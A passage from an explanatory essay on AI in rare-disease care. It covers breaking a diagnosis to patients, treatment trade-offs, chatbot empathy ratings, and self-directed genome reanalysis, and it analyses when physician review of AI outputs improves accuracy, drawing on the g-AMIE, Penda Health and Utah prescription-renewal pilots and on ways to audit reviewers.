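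Nine of the 13 mothers felt immediate relief, but only three of the 11 fathers did. Although the numbers are small, they suggest that a doctor may have to respond to opposite reactions from two parents at once.

Parents can grieve even when their child is alive. In *‘You constantly have to be switched on’*, a Dutch parent of a child with a disorder of the gene STXBP1 describes mourning a normal life, although the child is still there and happy. Parents of critically ill babies can find relief even in the worst result. A geneticist in *Delivering genome sequencing for rapid genetic diagnosis in critically ill children* recalls that it helped one couple to know that nothing could have kept their baby alive.

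A test that finds nothing can also cause grief. One parent in Peter and colleagues' study wanted to cry when sequencing found no cause, because the result felt final. In their survey, people with and without a diagnosis had similar levels of distress, though that comparison included only 64 people. Few regretted having the test, whatever the result.

Learning the diagnosis seems to calm parents on average. In *Evaluation of the parents' anxiety levels before and after the diagnosis*, current anxiety among 40 parents at a Turkish clinic fell after they learned the diagnosis, while their general tendency to be anxious didn't change significantly. Kyra, the patient in the Boston study, spoke of clarity and closure. But 53% of the patients and relatives whom Faye and colleagues surveyed said their social life had worsened since the diagnosis. The disease may have progressed in the meantime, so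 the diagnosis isn't necessarily the cause.

### What a diagnosis means for relatives

A genetic diagnosis gives information about relatives who never asked for a test. If one damaged copy of a gene is enough to cause the disease, each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy. If the disease occurs only when both copies are damaged, and both parents are healthy carriers, each further child has a 25% chance of having it. If the variant is new in the child, the risk for a brother or sister is usually around 1%. Without a diagnosis, a couple can't know which of these figures applies to them.

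*Psychosocial impact at the time of a rare disease diagnosis* lists worry about having children and an inability to make plans among the effects of a missing or late diagnosis. Stav Rones, a participant in the Boston research who has a neuromuscular disease, said in OpenAI's recorded discussion that family planning was one of the biggest things his diagnosis changed. He had first received a wrong diagnosis, which could have given him a wrong estimate of his children's risk. Catherine Brownstein recalls that the same hospital diagnosed a 91-year-old whose relatives in three generations had the condition. Although the diagnosis came late for him, his younger relatives could still use it.

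Of the 24 parents in Salzburg, 22 sought genetic counselling. A genetic counsellor explains how a disease is inherited, what a test could show and what choices people have, without telling them which choice to make. One mother in Salzburg had sought psychological help because she felt guilty that her daughter had inherited the disease from her. Relatives may also disagree about whether they want to know what a test could show. *Integrative Literature Review on the Lived Experiences of Parents of Children* describes tension over further testing in some families with older children or adolescents.

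### Telling the patient

In *Identifying the Impacts, Obstacles and Information Barriers for Parents of Children*, a mother recalls learning that her daughter's brain wasn't growing. A junior doctor mentioned it over the phone while explaining why the girl didn't need an operation.

A better conversation takes some preparation. In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old woman has the rare kidney cancer from the Seoul study, and it has spread. An image-recognition program flagged the possible diagnosis, a pathologist confirmed it, and a genetic test showed that she had inherited a harmful variant in the gene for fumarate hydratase. She has a 24-year-old daughter. Her doctor could go through five steps.

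1. The doctor asks what she already knows and how much she wants to hear today. Some people want survival figures at once and others never want them, and the medical record rarely shows which.

2. The doctor states the result in a sentence or two, then says what is certain and what isn't. The type of cancer and the inherited variant are certain, but the speed at which the cancer will grow is not. If the test had found only a variant of uncertain significance, the doctor would have to say that it might mean nothing. *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) warns that patients can take such results as false reassurance or become distressed by them.

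3. The doctor stops talking and responds to her reaction. If she blames herself for putting her daughter at risk, the doctor can point out that nobody chooses which copy of a gene to pass on. The details of treatment can wait until she is able to take them in.

4. They agree on a few next steps, such as a scan this week and an appointment about treatment the week after. She leaves with the name and number of someone to call in between. One of the Spanish patients had expected everything to become simpler once her disease had a name, but found that she didn't know whom to turn to.

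5. The doctor arranges genetic counselling and support. A counsellor can tell the daughter about her 50% risk and let her decide whether to have a test. Most carriers never develop kidney cancer, but regular scans can find one early. Psychological support may be more useful later than on the day. Most of the Salzburg parents thought a psychologist in the room would have helped little, though some looked for one afterwards.

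These steps address what patients and parents say went wrong, but we can't tell from interviews whether the steps lead to better outcomes. An AI system could help by writing a plain summary of the conversation or answering repeated questions, including at night. The doctor would still have to check the summary, since a wrong word about inheritance could alarm a whole family.

### A choice between more time and fewer side effects

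The woman now has to choose a treatment. The figures here are invented too. A combination of two drugs gives patients like her an average of 30 months to live, but makes them ill for about a week every month. A single drug gives an average of 24 months with few side effects.

If a month on the single drug counts as 1, let q be the value she puts on a month on the combination. The combination is better for her if

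30q > 24

so q has to be above 0.8. If she regards each week of illness as lost, q is about 0.75. The combination is then worth 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 months to her, and she should choose the single drug. Another patient might mind the illness less and put q at 0.9. The combination would be worth 27 months to him, and he should choose it. The two patients could have identical scans and blood tests and still need different treatments.

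The survival figures are uncertain, as they usually are for a rare cancer. With q at 0.75, the woman would switch to the combination if it gave her more than 24 / 0.75 = 32 months. That is only two months above the estimate of 30, a difference that a small trial couldn't detect. The doctor should therefore tell her that the choice is close and that neither option would be a mistake.

The formula also gives every month the same weight. If her daughter is getting married in the spring, she may care more about feeling well until then than about how she feels on average. Depression can also change the answer, because someone who expects nothing good from the future puts little value on more of it. The doctor should ask about her mood before accepting a refusal of treatment as her settled view. If she tries the combination, they should discuss it again after the first month, when she knows what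 the side effects are like.

A program could explain the options, ask the patient these questions and do the arithmetic. She might even answer it more frankly than she would answer a doctor who seems to favour one drug. But it would have trouble noticing that she looks at her husband before every answer.

### Sounding caring

Chatbots' written replies to patients are often rated as more empathetic than those of health professionals. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a comparison of answers to 195 questions posted online, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of their evaluations. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, found significantly higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of them. Human replies were rated higher in the other two, both from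 dermatology.

The reviewers could combine 13 of the studies, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long superseded. AI replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than human replies, or about two points on a 10-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

Length may partly explain the chatbot's higher ratings. Its answers to the 195 questions were much longer than the doctors', and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies receive higher ratings for compassion. The raters in these studies were also often reading about someone else's problem, and they judged only text.

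*Calibrating trust* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which 6,282 participants found the same AI replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The studies dealt with emotional support, so they don't show whether labelling medical advice as AI-written would lower patients' trust in it. A clinic could get higher ratings by hiding the AI's part in its messages, but patients who found out would have good reason to distrust everything else the clinic sent them.

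*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that AI could plausibly be empathic even if it can't feel, because medicine usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. This seems right, but a high rating for an AI's written reply is mainly evidence that it communicated well. It is weaker evidence that the AI understood the patient, since it might send the same reply to someone who is mildly worried and to someone who is desperate.

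The ratings also don't show that patients do better later. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newly diagnosed patients to written follow-up from a clinician, an AI system or both, then comparing their distress and treatment a year later. The Nairobi trial followed real patients, but its AI tool advised clinicians rather than comforting patients.

### Noticing distress or danger

A patient who is thinking of suicide needs someone to notice. In EURORDIS's survey, 31% of respondents had thought of suicide in the past six months. At that rate, a clinic with 200 patients would have about 60 who had. The clinic could use a program to ask all 200 the same screening questions every month, including any that a clinician might be too embarrassed to ask. It would have to make sure the questions covered suicide, because the eight-item depression form in EURORDIS's survey doesn't mention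 it and EURORDIS asked about it separately.

Screening questions work only if patients answer honestly, and a patient who fears she won't be believed may not. A doctor or nurse who sees her in person might notice that she has lost weight or stopped taking care of herself. But seeing a patient in person isn't enough, since the doctors who sent the Spanish woman away for years had done so. A fair comparison of screening questions and in-person assessment would count the patients in danger whom each misses, as well as the false alarms. Ratings of empathy can't replace these counts, because a warm reply to a message may still miss the danger in it.

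If a program flags a patient's message at two in the morning, someone must see the alert, reach the patient and be able to send help. A clinic that can't arrange this should tell patients so and give them a crisis line number.

### Being answerable over time

According to *Mental health care for rare disease in the UK*, distress can recur while people search for a diagnosis, when they receive it and as they come to terms with it. Of the 24 Salzburg parents, who had known the diagnosis for a median of two years, 13 reported strain in their marriage.

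Over such a period, a patient needs someone who knows the agreed plan, checks whether it worked and has the authority to change it. *Calibrating trust* argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable whenever advice requires clinical judgement. An AI system could keep the record and send the reminders, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinic. But if a drug makes the woman with kidney cancer miserable, a human prescriber has to change it and explain why the first choice was wrong.

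This person doesn't always have to be a doctor. A nurse, a genetic counsellor or a psychologist could do much of the work, but there are too few of them, and many patients would realistically have nobody to talk to without a chatbot. Among EURORDIS's respondents, 74% of those who needed psychological support from a specialist centre received none, and 55% of those who needed it from a family doctor or nurse received none.

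AI support is worth offering, provided nobody counts it as a replacement for human care. NSGC's *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling*, a newsletter of the American genetic counsellors' society, summarises a review in which AI companions moderately reduced loneliness. NSGC suggests using them between visits. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) hopes that AI will take over clerical work and give doctors more time with patients, though hospitals could just as easily use that time to book more appointments.

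### A diagnosis from an app or a chatbot

Some patients now find a diagnosis before their doctors do. Globes carried a Wall Street Journal report about Rachel Hinken, a mother in New York whose son Oliver was slow to walk and talk. At ten he was no taller than 1.22 metres, and doctors had told her he would catch up. She uploaded his photograph to Face2Gene, an app for health professionals that compares a face with the features of genetic syndromes. It found a strong match with a form of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, which can damage bones and joints. Genetic tests confirmed the match and showed that she had the syndrome too.

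The same report describes a specialist in postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. POTS is not rare, but doctors often miss it. The specialist has diagnosed people who had been ill for 50 years. She now sees patients within months of their first symptoms, because a chatbot suggested the condition.

Newspapers report the searches that succeed, so their stories can't show how often the apps are wrong, but one figure in the report gives a rough idea. About 20 of the 140 people who used a myasthenia gravis detection tool, which the consultancy ZS helped develop, later reported that they had received the diagnosis. For someone with unexplained weakness, a one-in-seven chance is well worth a doctor's visit. But the other 120 may have worried about a disease they didn't have, and nobody seems to have counted the tests and appointments that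 followed.

Even a correct answer can do harm if a patient finds it alone. A Romanian parent told EURORDIS that they had searched the internet after three years of physiotherapy failed to help their son. The answer seemed obvious, but it was so devastating that the parent, who had no support, stopped searching for a year and a half. Confirming the diagnosis then took two more years. A chatbot could have found the same answer sooner, but the parent might have reacted the same way.

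Danielle Carnival, who heads the Undiagnosed Diseases Network Foundation, told the newspaper that AI can help patients organise their records and find the right specialist. But she warned that more information can confuse people if it comes without a clear course of action, and that families already carry too much of the burden of becoming experts. AI also improves access more for some patients than for others. NSGC describes a study of 40 genetic conditions in dozens of languages, in which AI models' ability to recognise a condition varied substantially with the language.

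### Patients who reanalyse their own genomes

In *When genomic reanalysis leaves the laboratory* (2026), Finlayson and Rehm argue that patients will increasingly use consumer AI to search their own stored genetic data. According to NSGC's summary, they cite a general-purpose model that helped find new diagnoses in about 4.8% of unsolved cases, the same yield as in the Boston study. They propose rules for privacy and data sharing, and accredited clinical interpretation of patients' findings so that these can be used safely in ordinary care.

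Their prediction is plausible, because hospitals rarely have time to reopen old files, while a patient has good reason to repeat the search whenever a better model appears. Fidji Simo, who has POTS and left her post as OpenAI's second-in-command in July 2026 because of her health, used ChatGPT to analyse her whole genome and to collect ideas for tests to discuss with her doctor. She still advises OpenAI, so she isn't a neutral source, but taking the ideas to a doctor was a sensible way to use them.

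In Boston, analysts filtered the genetic data beforehand and reviewers judged every candidate the model produced, so NSGC understates the human work when it writes in its summary that the model needed "minimal expert input". A family at home would see the model's candidates without reviewers to judge them, and might not know that most were wrong.

Some decisions that follow are hard to reverse. A couple might decide against having children because of a variant that later turns out to be harmless, or a woman might tell her sister that she carries a fatal disease. Uploading a genome also exposes data about relatives who never agreed to it, and removing the patient's name doesn't make the DNA anonymous. These risks strongly support the accredited interpretation that Finlayson and Rehm propose. A ban would probably achieve less, since patients could stop telling their doctors what they had done.

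### How the doctor should respond

A doctor should not dismiss a diagnosis that a patient brings in just because a chatbot suggested it. A patient who has been told for ten years that everything is normal will hear the same message again, and may not come back. The doctor can start by asking what the patient typed in, which symptoms seemed to fit, and what worries them most about the answer.

She should then take the history and examine the patient before reading the chatbot's argument, for the same reason that she should record her own diagnosis before consulting an AI herself. An inexpensive test can often confirm or rule out the suggested diagnosis. She can check for POTS by measuring the patient's pulse lying down and again over ten minutes of standing. If the chatbot suggested a genetic syndrome, she can refer the patient to a geneticist. The geneticist who helped confirm the Hinkens'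 diagnosis considers AI tools better at suggesting directions and gathering studies than at making diagnoses.

If the patient brings a genetic variant found in a home analysis, an accredited laboratory should confirm it and a specialist should classify it before anyone changes a treatment, tells relatives or makes a decision about children. The doctor can ask how the patient will cope with the wait and offer support, since half of EURORDIS's respondents had none during their search for a diagnosis. If the suggestion turns out to be wrong, the patient is still ill and has no explanation, so the doctor should say which finding rules the disease out, what she will look for next and when they will meet again.

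## Deciding which steps need a doctor and checking that review works

Hospitals don't have enough doctors to check every search, dose and letter that their AI systems produce, so they have to decide which of these a doctor must approve. In 2026, two groups argued in leading medical journals that a doctor's review often fails to protect patients. One group expects AI to do some tasks better without a doctor, while the other wants to change the conditions doctors work under and hold institutions accountable for the results.

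### Two objections to the doctor's review

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors make the first argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that autonomous AI will likely be ready for some real-world work of this kind by 2030.

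Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once AI is consistently more accurate than doctors, a doctor who can overrule it will introduce more errors than she corrects. A synopsis, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), describes their main evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments of people working with AI. Collaboration improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

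Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that human review of AI fails because AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients, and clinicians lack the time and freedom to question an algorithm's output. In their summary, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces in *Who's really in the loop?*, they call human review "symbolic reassurance". They would treat AI as one input to a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

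*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to justify and document her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right. A cautious doctor might order the biopsy even though she thinks the tool is wrong.

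### The case for keeping doctors

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop for now, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also argues that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Emanuel replied in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays decisions about how to use and pay for it. His point about planning is fair, but it doesn't show that AI is safe on its own.

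Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a more specific objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as naming a diagnosis or following a guideline, and that hospitals have often improved such measures without improving patients' health. Much of the evidence also comes from simulated patients. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians, who saw only some of those cases. Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, against 37% for primary care physicians.

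Emanuel and his co-authors answer that most published studies understate what AI can do, because the models are old and researchers often tested them without preparing them for the task. That is probably true of written cases. But a real patient may forget to mention a drug or play down a symptom that a written case would state. A better model would reason better about the facts it receives, but only studies of real care can show how often it receives the right ones.

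Two of the four people who wrote the *JAMA* paper also have an interest in the answer. According to epocrates, one runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' first two reasons count against using AI alone as much as against human review. A system that works poorly for one group of patients would still do so without a reviewer. A hospital could do something about their third reason, lack of time and freedom. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene.

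### When a review improves accuracy

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose the AI's answer is right with probability p. The reviewing doctor keeps a right answer with probability a, and replaces a wrong answer with the right one with probability c. The final answer is then right with probability

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewing doctor corrects 40% of its errors, she fixes 40 of the 100 wrong answers. If she keeps 97% of the right answers, she changes 27 to wrong ones, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. If she keeps only 95%, she changes 45, and accuracy falls to 89.5%, slightly below the AI alone.

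Review improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more answers than she spoils:

(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

The table keeps c at 0.40 and shows how many right answers the doctor can spoil before her review lowers accuracy.

| AI is right | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers she can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 40% |
| 70% | 120 | 17% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

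DeepRare and liteOdyssey are near or below the top row, so a doctor who knows the candidate diseases has a lot of room to improve on their first suggestions. She would have to be almost perfect to improve on a dose calculator that is right 99% of the time. The argument made by Emanuel and his co-authors therefore applies best to routine tasks that AI already does very well, and least to the rare diseases that doctors find hardest.

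It can already apply to some rare diseases, though. In the Seoul kidney cancer study, the program alone was right 83% of the time, while the doctors who used it were right 72% of the time. The doctors were right about 80% of the time when the program was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. To match the program's overall accuracy, they would have had to be right in about 94% of the cases it got right.

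A hospital can also have the doctor review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI that is right in 90% of cases sends the doctor its 200 least certain answers out of 1,000, and these contain half of its 100 errors. A doctor who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of right answers would correct 20 answers and spoil seven or eight, which raises accuracy to about 91%. Having the same doctor review all 1,000 would lower accuracy. This approach works only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong, so the hospital has to test whether it is first.

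### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all mistakes equally. The doctor who keeps 95% of right answers corrects 40 errors and spoils 45 right answers per 1,000 cases. If the average error she corrects would have done 20% more harm than the average error she introduces, her review reduces total harm even though it lowers accuracy. For example, she might catch a few missed cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, which can kill within days, and order some unnecessary blood tests. Her review would increase total harm if she corrected trivial errors and introduced dangerous ones.

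The formula also treats p and c as fixed, but both depend on the information available. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90% on written cases to 80% in a clinic because nobody has told it about a rash. A doctor who sees the rash might now correct 60% of its errors. If she still keeps 95% of its right answers, the two together reach 88%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. These figures are invented, but they show how an AI that outperforms the pair on written cases could do worse than the pair in a clinic.

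Finally, the formula has no term for accountability. A patient who has been harmed needs someone to explain the decision and put it right, however accurate the system is on average.

### Approving every output: g-AMIE

In July 2025, Google researchers tested a system in which a doctor must approve the AI's medical advice before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the system, g-AMIE, which was built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced by newer models. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, while a second program screens each message to remove any personal medical advice. g-AMIE then writes a note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these beside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up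 consultation.

Actors played out 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same rules. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The supervising physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

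Independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. This is what the formula predicts when the AI is usually right. But the supervisors also corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and they often added urgent tests or a higher level of care.

The study may undervalue the supervisors' work. Some edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could mark this down even though it would harm nobody. The supervisors also couldn't question the patient themselves, which is a doctor's best chance of finding an error. They lacked the practical way to intervene that is necessary according to the Duke paper.

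Reviewing a g-AMIE case also took supervisors about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study, and the supervisors found it demanding. A clinic that reviewed this carefully could see perhaps two thirds more patients with the same doctors. It could see many more if the doctors skimmed, but their approval would then mean little.

### AI that warns the clinician: Penda Health

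At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, AI checks the clinician's work instead of the other way around. A clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, sees the patient and types notes, which GPT-4o checks in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, describes how the results appear as a traffic light, with green for no concern and red for a possible serious error. The clinical officer can ignore any warning.

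Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would have sent one child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Cases like this show how a warning can help, but a trial is needed to measure how often warnings do.

The 2025 study found fewer errors among clinicians with the tool, but the later trial was more rigorous. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible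 with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Clinical officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Ranji cites the trial as a case in which the process improved but the outcome didn't. The trial is weaker evidence against Emanuel and his co-authors, because it tested clinicians who could ignore the AI rather than AI alone.

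An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and disregarded 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This is the opposite of the pattern automation bias would produce, so the arrangement seems to replace the risk of accepting bad advice with the risk of rejecting good advice.

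This arrangement still makes sense when a clinician has to see the patient anyway. About 4% of the red warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the clinician could reject those. The model cost four cents per patient, and the typical consultation took 11 minutes with or without it. The trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

### AI that acts within limits: Utah's prescription renewals

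In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine blood tests.

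A doctor has so far authorised every renewal in Doctronic's Utah pilot, though most reports call the system autonomous. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without their review, about six or seven of every 100 requests would therefore have led to a renewal that the physicians disagreed with.

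Not all of those would have been errors, because doctors also disagree with one another. Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. The system was generally too cautious. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

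Deciding when the physicians should stop reviewing is harder. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class alone. Healthesystems describes the first phase as covering the first 250 patients. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs would provide little more than one renewal per drug. Even if 250 renewals in one class produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%.

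The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a licensed physician reviews every decision in the first phase. This answers the concern only for that phase. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the company expects to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five members of the board overseeing the programme is a doctor.

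Supporters and critics also disagree about what information a renewal requires. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the system works mainly from a record of dispensed drugs, which may not show that a patient has failing kidneys, is pregnant, or was taken off the drug by a hospital last week. The memorandum concedes that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It points out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs with little information, and that going without medicines also harms patients. It cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to patients not taking medicines as prescribed.

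Both points are reasonable, and the pilot should measure both kinds of harm. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. The system can ask about side effects, but it can't examine the rash. A fair comparison would count the side effects the system misses and the patients who would otherwise have run out of a needed drug.

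Utah has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that has prescribed acne creams and gels since October. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

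The low risk of the drugs justifies lighter review, but a 10% sample can miss errors. If the app issued 500 prescriptions a month and one in 100 was wrong, a physician who checked 50 would have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the five errors. By the time of the review, the patient would have had the cream for up to a month. That delay is tolerable for a dry-skin cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

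### Ranking the steps

To decide how much oversight a step needs, it helps to ask how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether somebody would notice it in time. The table applies these questions to some of the steps between a search and a treatment. The rankings are judgements, and a hospital with different patients could reasonably change them.

| Step | Harm from an error | Reversible? | Would anyone notice? | Suitable oversight |
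|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching new papers for unsolved cases | Usually small | Yes | A false match, yes; a missed one, rarely | AI alone, with regular tests on solved cases |
| Turning notes into HPO terms | Moderate | Yes, before treatment | Rarely | Short check by the doctor who examined the patient |
| Renewing a low-risk drug for a stable patient | Usually small | Usually | Often | AI within limits, with doubtful cases referred |
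| Renewing a blood thinner | Large | Often not | Perhaps too late | Clinician's approval and recent blood tests |
| Telling a family that a variant is the cause | Large | Only partly | Perhaps not for years | Specialist's approval and a certified laboratory |
| Ending the search for a diagnosis | Large if the disease is treatable | Yes, if someone reopens the case | Rarely | Doctor's decision, with a date for review |
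| Starting a treatment that can't be undone | Large | No | Too late | Approval by a doctor who has examined the patient, and the patient's consent |

A program's decision to end a search is harder to notice than a wrong suggestion, which leads to a test that may expose it, because the patient stops receiving tests. A hospital that lets AI sort its patients therefore needs to check some of the patients the AI rejected.

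Utah's memorandum shows how a rule can make a step safer without requiring a doctor's approval each time. The diuretic chlorthalidone can disturb blood salts without causing symptoms at first. The memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a physician at about three months, which would reveal an error the patient might not feel. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes asking about bleeding, neurological decline and other drugs before every refill, and sending any warning sign to a physician. It recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, altogether.

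The risk of serious harm is a reason to check a step, but a doctor's approval is not always the best check. If reviewers catch few errors of a certain kind, requiring their approval adds delay and false reassurance. A drug database may catch a dangerous interaction more reliably, and a laboratory can find a swapped sample, which reading the file would not reveal. A doctor is most useful where she can obtain information the AI doesn't have.

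### Auditing the review

A hospital that requires review can't assume that its reviewers catch errors. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports of approvals, refusals, agreement between the system and physicians, complaints and known harm. The reports are useful, but high agreement could mean either that the system is accurate or that the physicians have stopped checking.

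A hospital can tell the two explanations apart by planting known mistakes in some of the AI's reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should use old cases, or block the reports from taking effect, so that no planted mistake reaches a patient. The mistakes should resemble those the system really makes. For example, a report that gives too much weight to a common antibody is a better test than one that describes a prostate in a female patient.

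Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. The true catch rate, which is c in the formula, could be quite different because the sample is small. A standard method for proportions, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share (0.60), n is the number of planted errors (20) and z is 1.96. The result is about 39% to 78%.

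This range is too wide to show whether review helps. If the AI is right 90% of the time and reviewers keep 95% of its right answers, review improves accuracy only when c is above 45%, and the range includes values above and below that. If the reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 50% to 69%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that review helped.

The hospital also has to measure how often reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones, which it can't do with planted errors. This takes far more cases, because small differences matter: the result in the first example depended on whether reviewers kept 97% or 95% of correct answers. To estimate a rate near 96% to within one percentage point, the hospital would need roughly 1,500 reports that it could confirm were correct. A small hospital would have to pool its results with others.

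Override rates (how often reviewers change the AI's answer) are easier to collect. A rate near zero is worrying if the system is known to make errors, but a high rate isn't necessarily good. In Kenya, the expert panel had to judge each response before anyone could tell whether clinicians were right to disregard a warning. A hospital can do the same with a random sample of overrides and approvals, ideally once the diagnosis is confirmed.

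Time per case can reveal that a review is only a formality. If a physician has an hour to approve 120 prescription renewals, she has 30 seconds for each and can't look up a kidney result. Short times don't prove carelessness, because an easy renewal may need only a glance. The hospital should compare the time reviewers spent on planted errors they caught with the time they spent on those they missed, and reduce the workload if they spent less time on the missed ones.

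It should also count the suggestions that reviewers investigate and reject, and the hours spent investigating them. A system that finds one more diagnosis a year but takes up three months of a geneticist's time may delay other patients' diagnoses.

Finally, the hospital should break all these results down by patients' ancestry and language. A geneticist who reads one report at a time can't see that the system fails more often for one group, as Abulibdeh and colleagues warn. Suppose reviewers catch 54 of 80 planted errors in English-language cases but only six of 20 in cases that needed a translator. The overall rate is 60%, but the second group's rate is 30%, with a range of about 15% to 52%. Ancestry matters for genetic results because a variant that is rare in the databases may be common in a population that few researchers have sequenced.

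An audit helps only if someone can act on its findings. If reviewers miss too many errors, the hospital could give them more time, send the cases to a specialist, or replace their approval with a laboratory test. If the system is at fault, someone has to be able to switch it off. Utah's AI office kept that power over Doctronic. A hospital should decide who holds it before using the system on patients.

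## Assigning legal responsibility and informing the patient

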